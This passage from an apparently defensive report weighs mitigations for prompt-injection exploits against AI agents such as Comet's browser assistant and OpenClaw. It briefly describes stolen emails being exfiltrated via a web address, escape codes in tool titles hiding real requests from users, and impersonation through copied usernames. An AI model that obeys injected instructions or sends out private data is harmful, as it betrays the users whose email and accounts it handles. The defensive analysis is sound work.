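The first recommendation gives the strongest protection because it works whatever the attacker writes. Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and outside communication the "lethal trifecta". Comet's assistant had all three, and removing any one would have stopped the theft, but also removed much of the browser's appeal. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers use a narrower measure that stops an agent from automatically opening web addresses that are not already public. This could have blocked the Comet exploits that put the stolen emails into a web address, while still letting the assistant read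 email and ordinary web pages.

Controls at every entry point would have helped less with Moltbook. OpenClaw's wrapper, for example, would have added a warning to each post, but the model might have ignored it. Asking a person for approval can also fail. The Forum warns that users who click through requests provide only an illusion of oversight, and the escape codes in OpenClaw's tool titles could have hidden the real request even from a careful user.

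Neither document clearly addresses OpenClaw's display-name flaws. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend strong cryptographic identities for agents and the services they call, but the flaws concerned the identity of people sending messages to the agent. A developer could follow that advice and still have an agent that accepts orders from a stranger who has copied a friend's username.

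The agencies also tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. Following this advice would have kept both Comet and OpenClaw away from private email, but it would also rule out many of the tasks people install such agents to do.
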